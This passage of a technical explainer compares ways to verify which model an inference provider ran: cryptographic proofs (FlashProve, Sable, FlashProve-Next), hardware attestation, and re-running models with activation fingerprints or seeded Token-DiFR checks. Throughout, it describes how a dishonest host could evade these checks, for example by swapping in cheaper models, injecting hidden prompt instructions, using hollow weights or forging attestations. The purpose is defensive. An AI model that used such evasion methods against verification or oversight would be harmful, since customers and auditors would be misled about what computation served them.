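The insurer couldn't use FlashProve as it stands, because the insurer's requests are about 4,096 tokens long and FlashProve accepts at most 1,024. Solberg, who built a competing system, also points out that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, showing that it was the model's most probable choice given the preceding text. If a summary has 300 tokens, a proof of the last one does not show that the model chose the other 299. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser standard than requiring each to be the most probable choice.

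FlashProve does not check random sampling either, and a truncated reply passes as a complete one. A host could therefore drop the last two payments from a summary and still supply a valid proof. The insurer's stricter invariant B would catch the omission because it requires every payment in the claim file to appear in the summary.

### Sable

Sable proves the whole reply, including every generated token and the stopping rule. It also covers random sampling by deriving the seed from a fresh number that the customer supplies with the request. Otherwise, a provider could try many seeds and return the reply it liked best, such as the shortest one, while truthfully claiming that the promised model had written it.

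On one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, Sable proves Qwen2.5-32B's computation on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. This is 41 to 50 times as long as Sable's own serving program takes to compute the same tokens. That ratio is not directly comparable with FlashProve's 72 to 94, because the two systems use different models, chips and baseline serving programs. Sable can also handle much longer texts, taking 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens.

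For the insurer's 10,000 daily summaries, proofs would cost about $640 a day and keep 11 such GPUs busy around the clock. Each proof is about 141 MB, so a day's proofs would fill 1.4 terabytes. Checking them would be much easier. One processor core can check a proof in 19 seconds, so three cores could keep up.

The insurer can save most of this money with spot checks. It waits until the host has delivered the day's summaries, picks 299 at random, and asks for proofs of those. The host can still produce them, because in Sable the same weights, prompt and seed always give the same reply. Proving all 299 takes less than eight hours on one GPU and costs about $19. If the host substituted another model on 1% of requests, the check has a 95% chance of catching it. The insurer must count a missing proof as a failure, since a host that used a cheaper model would otherwise report a technical problem.

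Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a few numbers derived from the weights, like a(4) in the example above, and each number gives an equation that the weights must satisfy. Solberg estimates that after about 20,000 proofs these equations would be enough to recover the weights. At one proof per summary, the insurer would reach that point in two days. This doesn't matter for an open-weight model, but it rules out Sable for a company that keeps its weights secret.

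Openly available weights also let anyone check that the commitment belongs to the named model, instead of taking the host's word for it. The insurer can download Qwen2.5-32B, convert it with Sable's published program, calculate the Merkle root and compare it with the root that the host published. It needs to do this only once.

### The integer version of the model

Models normally run with floating-point numbers, but FlashProve and Sable use integer arithmetic, so their proofs apply to an integer version of the model. An honest provider that serves the floating-point version and tries to prove its replies afterwards will often fail.

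Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the original on the same Wikipedia text, and the two agreed on the most probable next token at 86.3% of positions. At that rate, most of their replies would diverge after a few words. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. About a third of this increase came from using only 8 bits to store certain numbers in the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones.

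These figures exaggerate how much less useful the replies become, because a different word is often just as good. On two newer models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the integer version came within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A better way of dividing the scale of the attention scores between two sets of numbers also removed 23% and 53% of the two models' loss in perplexity, without increasing the computation needed for the proof.

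FlashProve's integer version of Maverick picked a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Anthropic's team did not test it on whole tasks, so its effect on answer quality is unknown. The integer version is also built from a compressed copy of Maverick with 4-bit weights. A valid proof would show a customer that this compressed copy produced the answer, but that may not be the model promised in a contract for "Llama 4 Maverick".

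The insurer's contract should therefore name the integer version and its commitment, and the host has to use that version for every summary that might be audited. The insurer can't tell from a loss of one or two points on school mathematics how often the integer version will misread a repair bill. Before signing, it should run both versions on old claim files and compare how often their summaries violate B and C.

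### Proving only a sample of the computation

A provider can also save time by leaving most of the computation unproved. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals only the entries along randomly chosen paths through it. They tested it on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, as an alternative to full proofs that take minutes.

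*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs and applies them to the ordinary floating-point model. It is the work of an independent researcher, not Anthropic. The model runs as usual while a small program records its intermediate values. The provider then commits to this record, and a hash selects which blocks of the computation and which steps of token generation to prove. For each block, the proof shows that the output lies within an agreed rounding error, given the inputs the model actually used. Because each proof starts from these recorded inputs, errors cannot build up from layer to layer.

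Song gives two reasons for avoiding an integer version of the model. First, customers want proof about the model that actually served them. Second, an honest provider cannot prove a reply when the two versions disagree, and whether they disagree depends on the model's hidden activations. Someone who sends enough requests and notes which proofs fail could learn something that the proof was supposed to hide.

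Checking only random samples weakens the guarantee. By default, FlashProve-Next accepts a reply if less than half of the computation, weighted by the work it takes, lies outside the allowed error and less than half of the tokens violate the sampling rule. If half the blocks are bad, 105 random samples all miss them with probability 2^-105, so a provider that makes 2^64 attempts has about a 2^-41 chance of escaping detection. The system draws 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in total. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth raises the total to 2,073 samples and makes the proof take 6.6 times as much work.

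Song chose the threshold with common cost-cutting methods in mind. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every block wrong. Quantizing all the matrix multiplications put 68% of the computation outside the allowed error, or 100% under a stricter rule that also counts steps connected to a bad block. In both cases, the samples would almost certainly expose the provider.

The threshold protects much less against someone who wants to change what a reply says. An attacker who alters one payment in a summary changes a few tokens out of several hundred, far less than half, or even a tenth, of the total. Song says FlashProve-Next is not meant to prevent small changes to the output. If the insurer worries about tampering as well as cost-cutting, it needs a proof that covers every token.

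A provider could also cheat by exploiting how FlashProve-Next counts bad computation. Song estimates that one such method could skip about 70% of the work of reading a long prompt while only about 4% of the computation counted as bad. Nobody has measured how much this would damage the replies. Song excludes the method from the guarantee because its only purpose would be to defeat the system.

Honest providers also need to pass. Song tested 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication from five models and found no false rejections. With 95% confidence, this rules out only a false-rejection rate above about 1.6 per million blocks. Each proof samples 315 blocks, so a rate just below that could still reject one honest reply in 2,000. Song's target is one in a million, so the case for meeting it depends on mathematical bounds on rounding and on whether real chips stay within them.

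FlashProve-Next is also at an earlier stage than the other two systems. Its most complete test used a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and a proof with 153 samples took 450 seconds of GPU time. A test with a 30-billion-parameter model covered only one part of the system and left the relevant weights public.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters |
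| Coverage | One token by default | Every token, the sampling and the stopping rule | Random samples of the computation |
| Speed | About 110 tokens per second in batches | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 450 seconds per proof |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB | 8 MB |
| Version of the model | Integer | Integer | Ordinary floating-point |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Of the three, Sable best fits the insurer, which uses an open-weight model and long requests. A company that sells access to a secret model would have to accept FlashProve's short window or wait for something like FlashProve-Next to work at full size.

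### Making proofs smaller

Sable's proofs are large enough to inconvenience an insurer and seriously hinder someone who wants to check a reply on a phone. One remedy is a recursive proof, a second, shorter proof that the verifying program accepted the first. The customer downloads and checks only the second. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025) builds an entire system by nesting zero-knowledge proofs. It needs no trusted setup, the preparatory step in some proof systems that creates a secret number its holder could use to forge proofs.

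The second proof has to cover everything the verifying program does, and in Sable most of the difficulty is in the hashing. Solberg reduced the hashing from 17.8 million to 4.2 million basic steps for a 4,096-token proof. At the measured 2.8 microseconds per step, proving the equations for the hashing would take about 12 seconds, a modest addition to the original 92.5. But Solberg has not finished the rest of the recursive proof. That proof is also supposed to supply the zero knowledge that Sable lacks.

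### Trusting the verifying program

The soundness error describes the protocol as specified, but the insurer relies on a program, and a bug in it could let a false proof through. Anthropic had another reason to worry about such bugs, because its Claude models helped write FlashProve, and Constantin reports that the team found some of Claude's choices hard to audit.

The team therefore wrote a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean. The Lean verifier comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic still does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so someone has to compare them by hand.

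The program that makes the proofs has no formal guarantee. This is a smaller risk for the customer than for the provider. A correct verifier will reject a false proof however the provider made it, but a bug in the program might leak the provider's weights. Customers can reduce their own risk by also checking some of the proofs with the Lean verifier.

### A large model that does little work

If the weights are secret, a customer may still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct proof. Suppose a provider advertises a model with 400 billion parameters, publishes its architecture and commits to its weights. A valid proof shows that the reply came from running the committed weights in that architecture, but not that those weights perform as well as the architecture allows.

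Gong and colleagues show that a provider can fill a large architecture with weights that make it behave exactly like a much smaller model. The provider answers customers with the small model, which costs less to run. When an auditor asks for a proof, the provider proves that the large model produces the same reply. The proof is valid because both models give the same answer, but the auditor cannot use it to tell this large model from a genuine one.

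The proof is still sound, because the statement it proves is true. The mistake is to treat the number of parameters as evidence of the work done. The paper finds this mistake in explanations of the technology by Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, and CoinGecko, a cryptocurrency data company. The provider saves most when it proves only a few audited replies, because producing a proof takes so much more computation than producing an answer.

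The attack fails when the verifier can compare the commitment with a known model. Gong and colleagues exclude two such cases. If the weights are public, as with the insurer's model, anyone can calculate the correct commitment, and hollow weights would give a different one. If the weights are secret but the commitment is tied to a trusted reference, the provider cannot swap in hollow weights. An independent evaluator might examine the weights, test the model and publish the results with the model's commitment. Customers who receive proofs under that commitment know that they are using the model the evaluator tested, and for most of them the test results matter more than the model's size.

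The gap could be more serious for regulators. Razzaq suggests using FlashProve to confirm that a company's chips are busy answering requests, as part of an agreement to slow down AI development. A company with a hollow model could present valid proofs that appear to show much more work than it did, and use the spare chips for training. A regulator would need to inspect the weights or measure the chips' activity directly.

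### When a proved reply is wrong

None of these proofs shows that a reply is true. A provider could produce a valid proof for the clerk's wrong total of 1,707 as easily as for the right one. A proof of inference can settle only invariant A of the insurer's four.

A valid Sable proof helps the insurer find out why a summary has a wrong total. The proof shows that the host did not substitute another model, cut the reply short or add instructions to the prompt. The insurer can then look for the fault in the model, its own prompt or the claim file, and it has no grounds for asking the host for a refund.

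## Relying on signed statements from hardware

Proving a reply takes dozens of times as much computing as generating it. Hardware attestation can add as little as 1–3%, and it works with the ordinary floating-point version of a model. But the insurer has to trust the chip manufacturers, whoever controls the building that houses the server, and whoever reviewed the software.

### How a chip signs a measurement

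The method needs a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the chip isolates from everything else on the machine. Intel's version for servers, TDX, creates a confidential virtual machine, which works like a separate computer inside the host's server. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds, so the host can run the machine but cannot read or alter what happens inside. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how NVIDIA extends this protection to its GPUs by encrypting their links to the processor and to each other.

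When the protected machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. This hash is called the measurement. The client then sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the attestation as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce).

The signing key stays inside the hardware, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the value it expects. It sends its data only if both checks succeed.

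The software measurement may not include the model's weights, which the program often loads later from disk. The GPU's own report does not cover the weights either, because the reference values in NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* are for NVIDIA's hardware and software, not a customer's model. The program therefore has to hash the weights itself and sign the result. The client can trust this hash only if it already trusts the program that calculated it.

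### Tying one reply to the measurement

So far the client knows which program started on the server, but not whether a particular summary came from it. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, make this connection with a second key. They designed KNOX for regulators who need to test AI systems without seeing the weights, but the insurer could use the same steps:

1. When the protected machine starts, the program inside it generates a new signing key.
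2. The program puts the public half of the key into the attestation, so the hardware's signature covers both the measurement and the key.
3. For each reply, the program signs a hash of the weights, the model's input and its output.
4. The client checks the reply's signature with the public key, and checks the key against the attestation.

The hardware has to produce its slow signature only once, and each reply then needs one ordinary signature. In KNOX's tests, attestation added less than 1% to the running time. Because the signature covers the input, the host cannot reuse an old summary for a different claim. The insurer can add a new random number to each request to prevent reuse when the same claim comes up twice.

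A valid signature is only one of the things the client has to check.

| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The nonce is the one the client just sent | The host replays an attestation from before it changed the software |
| The measurement equals the expected value | The hardware has correctly signed for a different program |
| The weights hash equals the hash of the named model | The right program has loaded a cheaper model |
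| The manufacturer has not revoked the certificates, and the firmware is up to date | The attestation comes from a stolen key or a machine with a known flaw |
| The evidence covers both the processor and the GPU | The protected program sends its work to an unprotected GPU |
| Debug mode is off | The operator may be able to inspect or change the protected program |
| The attestation contains the key that signed the reply | The reply comes from another machine |

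Intel (2026) warns in its guide to GPU attestation that a GPU alone is not a complete trusted execution environment, because the CPU sets up the encrypted channel and establishes trust in the GPU. Intel's verification service therefore checks the CPU's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. It then returns one signed result covering both, with separate fields for the nonce, the measurements, the certificates and debug mode.

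If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a result. The insurer's program should then hold back the claim files and try again. If it sent them anyway, a dishonest host could avoid the check by blocking the connection.

The insurer can calculate the expected weights hash from the public weights, as it can with Sable's commitment. It can independently calculate the expected measurement of the host's software only if the host publishes the code.

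### Signed receipts

A provider can also sign its replies without any special hardware. In Guan's proposed scheme, AEX, the provider signs a hash of the request together with a hash of the reply. If the reply arrives in pieces, each piece's hash feeds into the next, so removing or reordering a piece breaks the chain. The customer can require a signed receipt, and a provider that cannot supply one should then return an error.

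A receipt like this is useful when the insurer trusts the host but not the companies that carry the traffic between them. If one of those companies cuts the last two payments from a summary, the summary will no longer match the receipt. The insurer can also use the receipt in a dispute to show what the host sent.

The receipt does not show how the host produced the reply, so a host that ran a cheaper model can sign a valid receipt for a reply labelled with the promised model's name. Guan says AEX does not prove which weights the provider used or rule out a hidden prompt. An attested signing key is harder to misuse, because only the measured program can sign with it.

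Attesting a part of the service that doesn't run the model doesn't verify which model answered. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) attests a gateway, a program that forwards requests to an outside model provider. The customer can verify the gateway but still has to trust the provider's claim about the model. The gateway handled 30 live requests to a model recorded as gpt-5.5, and checking the attestation took less than 5 milliseconds, once per session.

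### Overhead on current GPUs

Confidential computing mainly slows communication, while the GPU's calculations run at almost full speed. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured this by running the same workloads on servers with NVIDIA B200 GPUs, with the protection on and off. Sending one instruction from the processor to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the protected instruction had to pass through an encrypted channel.

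Generating one token can take many such instructions. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that used about 181 per step. Protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the instructions one at a time, but 1.04 times as long when the program recorded the whole sequence in advance and submitted it at once.

Real serving programs showed a similar difference. Some standard configurations lost 30–40% of their speed, while well-configured ones lost less than 1% on one GPU, about 1.5% on four and about 3% on eight. These figures exclude the time needed to start the protected machine and check its attestation.

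Results on the older H100 vary more. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, fell by 4–8%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that replies took about 21% longer with one model and 27–30% longer with another. The first paper's figure is for throughput and the second's are for response time, and a host should test its own model before promising a speed. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that on the H200 the overhead is high for short inputs and small batches but falls as inputs or batches grow. This favours the insurer, whose requests are long and can wait for a full batch.

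At the speed of Solberg's serving program, generating a day's 10,000 summaries takes about six GPU-hours. A 3% overhead would add 11 minutes, and even a 30% overhead would add less than two hours. Proving all the summaries with Sable takes about 257 GPU-hours. The attestation overhead is therefore small enough for the insurer to have every summary attested, not just a sample.

### Where the hardware is in use

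Cai and colleagues noted in 2025 that attestation depends on providers choosing to adopt it, and none of the four large providers that Ansari examined in 2026 offered it with their model replies. Hardware that supports it is easier to get. Intel's service supports attestation for the H100 and B200 on companies' own premises and at certain cloud providers. Alibaba Cloud documents a service that protects the processor and GPU and lets an application request a signed report on the GPU's firmware and hardware. Phala sells confidential computing through its cloud service, and Meta uses SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX, in WhatsApp.

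An outside host running an open-weight model could rent such a machine and pass the attestation on to the insurer. A customer of a closed model has to wait until the model's owner offers attestation. Attestation can work with secret weights. In the reference design in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a separate service releases decryption keys only after checking the processor and GPU. This would let a model's owner send encrypted weights to a machine that someone else operates.

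### Trusting the manufacturer and its firmware

Unlike a proof of inference, an attestation depends on the honesty and security of the manufacturer. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's root keys, or could force the company to use them, could certify a false attestation. The risk is remote for an insurer buying summaries but serious for governments checking each other's AI systems. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

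The client also relies on firmware, the low-level software that enforces the isolation. Outsiders can review only some of it. When Google examined version 1.5 of TDX, it could not review the source code of a component called MCHECK because the code was unavailable. The review also left out attacks that extract secrets from a program's pattern of memory use.

Flaws in this layer can undermine attestation completely. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that researchers had found a flaw in AMD's processors that let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports without physical access. Manufacturers respond to such flaws with new firmware. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes how the company adds the updated components to the set that clients check. The insurer must therefore keep its own reference values current and reject machines whose operators have not installed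 the updates.

### Physical access to the server

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a recent server could recover attestation keys. An attacker with such a key can sign a convincing attestation for a program that runs with no protection. The research covered current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also broke attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on the processor.

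In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD takes the same position on SEV-SNP and adds that it does not plan to provide mitigations.

Intel and AMD have offered some partial remedies. Intel has updated its revocation lists to limit the use of exposed keys, but a client with an old copy may still accept a false attestation. Intel (2025) also recommends an optional memory protection on its newer processors against one of the earlier physical attacks. In December 2025, AMD released firmware to address a different physical attack (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*), although it also considered that attack out of scope.

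Some operators add their own protections. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports Meta as saying that WhatsApp's safeguards would stop such an attacker from impersonating its servers. Phala (2025) told customers they remained protected, but acknowledged that attestation alone does not prove where a workload runs.

Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out that an attestation looks the same whether the server is in a guarded data centre or a garage. This is a serious gap for a customer who doesn't trust the host. Flashbots, which runs its own services on TDX machines, proposes tying each attestation to a second security chip that the data centre's owner has certified. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) reports a working version of this on Google Cloud.

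Intel's proposal is simpler. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The machine's attestation contains an identifier, and the client looks for a cloud company's statement covering that identifier. An attacker's own server would have no such statement. The method depends on careful record-keeping, since a company that sells an old server must cancel the statement for it.

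This helps the insurer more if the host rents servers from a large cloud company, because the endorsement then shows that the machine belongs to a business with little reason to help the host cheat. If the host owns the servers, the endorsement only identifies the party the insurer is trying to check. In that case, the insurer could ask for cryptographic proofs of a few randomly chosen summaries, since the host could not forge these proofs with a stolen attestation key.

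### A hidden prompt in the measured software

A host that wants to save money has a much easier option than attacking its own servers. Suppose the insurer's contract defines invariant A with two hashes, one of the weights of Qwen2.5-32B and one, supplied by the host, of its serving software. Every attestation is fresh, covers the processor and the GPU, and contains both hashes.

However, the serving software adds an instruction to each prompt to keep the narrative under 100 words, which lowers the host's costs. The attestation still satisfies invariant A as the contract words it, because the measured software is the software the host named, but the model did not receive the prompt the insurer thought it had agreed to.

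The other invariants may not reveal the problem. To stay under 100 words, the model leaves out the claimant's reason for filing late, and a claims handler rejects a claim that deserved a closer look. B still holds because the payments are complete and add up, and C holds because the claim file supports every sentence.

Signing the prompt as well does not always reveal the extra sentence. KNOX includes the model's input in the signed hash. If that input is the full text the model received, the extra sentence changes the hash, and the insurer can calculate the hash of the agreed prompt and see that the two differ. But a host could write its software to add the sentence after calculating the hash. The signature would then match the insurer's prompt, and only someone who read the code would know.

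To close the gap, the host has to publish the source code, including any standing instructions, and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same program. The insurer or an independent reviewer then:

- reads how the software assembles the prompt and what it signs,
- compiles the code and calculates the expected measurement,
- compares that value with the one in the attestation.

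If the host wants to keep its code secret, an auditor can do this privately and sign the approved measurement. The insurer then has to trust the auditor as well.

The reviewer also has to look for anything that can change after the machine starts. A program could download its instructions from another server each morning without changing its measurement. KNOX, for example, creates new restrictions for each task, and Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware's attestation alone cannot confirm that the program applied them. They suggest adding the restrictions to a register that the chip updates and signs while the machine is running. For the insurer's host, it is simpler to store the standing instructions in the measured software and give that software no way to load others.

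With the code public, the reviewer would find the 100-word limit before the insurer sent any claims. The insurer could then reject the limit, or accept it for a lower price and add it to the agreed prompt. Any later change to the software produces a new measurement, and the insurer's program should not send claim files until someone has reviewed the new version.

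## Re-running the model and comparing traces

The insurer's host runs an open-weight model, so the insurer can download the same weights and repeat the calculation without needing a cryptographic proof or having to trust a chip manufacturer. The insurer needs a GPU with enough memory for the model (about 64 GB for Qwen2.5-32B at two bytes per weight) and a way to tell differences caused by rounding from those caused by a substituted model.

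### Why two honest runs give different numbers

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, the representable numbers between 256 and 512 are two apart. 256 + 1 is 257, which rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if the two 1s are added first, the result is 256 + 2 = 258.

A GPU splits each long sum among many small processors and combines their partial results. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain that the order of addition depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many requests the server is handling. They cite a test in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab ran the same prompt through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different replies.

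He's remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, small GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever else the server is doing. Two runs with the same model, software and type of GPU then agree exactly, so the verifier can reject any difference. The host loses some speed because it can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work for each batch. The insurer also has to own the same type of GPU and run the same software. Solberg's Sable uses integer arithmetic to achieve exact agreement, but this requires serving an altered version of the model.

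Most hosts use their own mix of chips and software, so Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers will usually have to tolerate small differences.

Re-running a reply is faster than generating it. A model writes one token at a time, but the verifier already has the whole reply and can feed it to the model together with the prompt. One pass then gives the activations and logits at every position, often at three to five times the throughput of generation. The verifier always continues from the host's text, so if one token differs, the later tokens can still be compared. At the speed of Solberg's serving program, the insurer could re-run its 299 randomly chosen summaries in about 11 minutes, while proving them with Sable takes almost eight hours.

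### Fingerprints of activations

If the host also sends some of its activations, the insurer can compare them with its own. Storing all of them would take too much space. Even the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, produces 8,192 bytes per token. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, reduce this about a thousandfold by keeping only the largest values, which rounding affects least. The procedure is as follows:

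1. After every 32 tokens, the host takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer.
2. It encodes them as a polynomial and sends its coefficients.
3. The verifier passes the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model and finds its own 128 largest activations.
4. It evaluates the host's polynomial at those positions and compares the results with its own values.

With the polynomial, the host doesn't have to send the positions. If the activations at positions 1 and 2 are 3 and 5, the host can send the line 1 + 2x. A verifier that finds its own largest activations at positions 1 and 2 can recover both values by substituting x = 1 and x = 2. At any other position, the polynomial gives a meaningless number, which will usually count as a mismatch. With 128 activations, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes. A 300-token summary would need ten fingerprints, plus one for the prompt. Together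 they would take less than 3 KB, compared with 141 MB for a Sable proof.

TOPLOC compares the exponent and mantissa of each floating-point number separately. In 3.2 × 10⁵, the exponent 5 gives the size and the mantissa 3.2 gives the digits. TOPLOC rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

Ong and colleagues chose these limits after measuring honest runs. Across different GPUs and implementations of the attention layers, at most 28 exponents differed. When the host used a different model, at least 125 differed. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos, changed at least 67. In these tests, TOPLOC accepted every honest run and flagged every run with a changed model or prompt.

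Quantization is harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and did not test 4-bit weights. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues tested 4-bit weights in *TensorCommitments* (2026), and TOPLOC caught only 62% of the substitutions at its standard limits. When Karvonen and colleagues fitted the limits to each model, TOPLOC fingerprints revealed 4-bit weights within a few tokens, so the fixed limits probably explain many of the misses. However, the attacker in the *TensorCommitments* test could choose which parts of the model to compress, which may also have made detection harder.

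### A matching fingerprint does not show who wrote the text

The main objection to fingerprints is that a match doesn't prove the promised model generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a host could take any text, run the promised model over it once and send genuine fingerprints. The verifier would get the same activations from the same text, so the check would pass. They say the fingerprint proves "reconstructability" but not "generation authenticity".

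For example, the insurer's host could write each summary with a small model and use Qwen2.5-32B only to calculate the fingerprints. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this. The host could also delete the claimant's reason for filing late and calculate fingerprints for the edited text.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that the host gains little, since it still has to run the full model over every token. This is only a partial answer, because reading a finished text is several times more efficient than writing it, so the host could still save money. The argument also doesn't apply to a host that wants to change the text for some other reason.

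### Replaying the request with a shared seed

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, answers the objection by checking how the host chose each token. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, each token has the same probability as under the usual exp(z/T) rule. The seed fixes the random numbers, so anyone with the seed and the weights can work out which token should come next.

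1. The insurer sends a seed with its request.
2. The host generates the reply with that seed and returns only the text.
3. The insurer passes the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model to get the logits at each position.
4. It adds the same random numbers and finds the token with the highest total.
5. It subtracts the total for the host's token from this highest total. If the two tokens match, the gap is zero.
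6. It caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the choice is between "paid", with a logit of 2.0, and "owed", with a logit of 1.6. The seed produces the random numbers 0.1 and 0.9, which bring the totals to 2.1 and 2.5, so the expected token is "owed". If the host sent "paid", the gap between the totals is 0.4. Rounding rarely causes a gap this large. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about 99.9% of tokens had a gap of 0.15 or less. When the host used 4-bit weights, about 1% of tokens had a gap above 1.

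A model could write many plausible summaries of the same insurance claim, but a given seed fixes almost every token. A summary that came from a smaller model, or that the host edited heavily, will differ from the expected tokens in many places. The host could find the expected tokens by running the promised model, but then it would be providing the reply the insurer paid for.

Without the seed, the insurer could still calculate the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the model finds the host's tokens on average. But a host can manipulate this average. Karvonen and colleagues served Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights and lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.89, which returned the cross-entropy to the level expected from an honest host. Cross-entropy then detected the change barely better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

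### How many tokens Token-DiFR needs

*DiFR* is best known for showing that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad sample scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

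The exact AUC for the model Qwen3-30B-A3B is 0.9993, but this includes thresholds with far more false alarms than an insurer could accept. If only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1% count, the AUC at 300 tokens is 0.977, on a scale where guessing still scores 0.5. The table gives this stricter measure for four kinds of deviation. The "8-bit cache" is a compressed store of the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

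| Tokens averaged | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

Token-DiFR needs many tokens to detect a slightly altered model because that model usually picks the same tokens as the original. With 4-bit weights, 92–93% of tokens still matched the verifier's choice, compared with about 97–99% in most honest runs.

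If the host uses 4-bit weights for every summary, the insurer's spot check of 299 summaries, at 300 tokens each, provides about 90,000 tokens, far more than enough to detect the change. If the host uses them for only 1% of summaries, the sample will contain about three bad ones, and averaging over all the tokens would hide them. The insurer then has to judge each summary on its own 300 tokens, so it will miss some bad summaries or flag some good ones.

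A second method in the paper, Activation-DiFR, makes it easier to judge a single summary. The host multiplies its activations by an agreed random matrix, which condenses thousands of numbers into a few while roughly preserving the distances between sets of activations. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two results. For 4-bit weights, the ordinary AUC was 0.9997 with two tokens and rounded to 1.0000 with four. The host also sends 25–75% less data than with TOPLOC.

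But Activation-DiFR is a fingerprint, so the host can calculate it for text that another model wrote. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods when the stakes are high, because Token-DiFR checks how the host chose the tokens and Activation-DiFR detects small changes to the model.

### Testing real hosts

At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so no seed is needed. Karvonen and colleagues used this to test five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to those of the 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Results from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference.

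A large gap does not show that a host is cheating. Cerebras and DeepInfra both used an older prompt template with a different standing instruction, which probably explains much of their gaps. An insurer that finds such a gap should compare the full prompts before accusing the host of changing the model.

A dishonest host could also pass a test at temperature zero by serving the promised model only at that temperature and using a cheaper one for everything else. To check ordinary summaries, the insurer needs the host to accept seeds and use a known sampling program, such as the one in vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models.

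### Choosing how much difference to accept

The trade-off between missed substitutions and false alarms gets worse when the insurer accepts several kinds of hardware and software, because the threshold has to allow for the noisiest of them.

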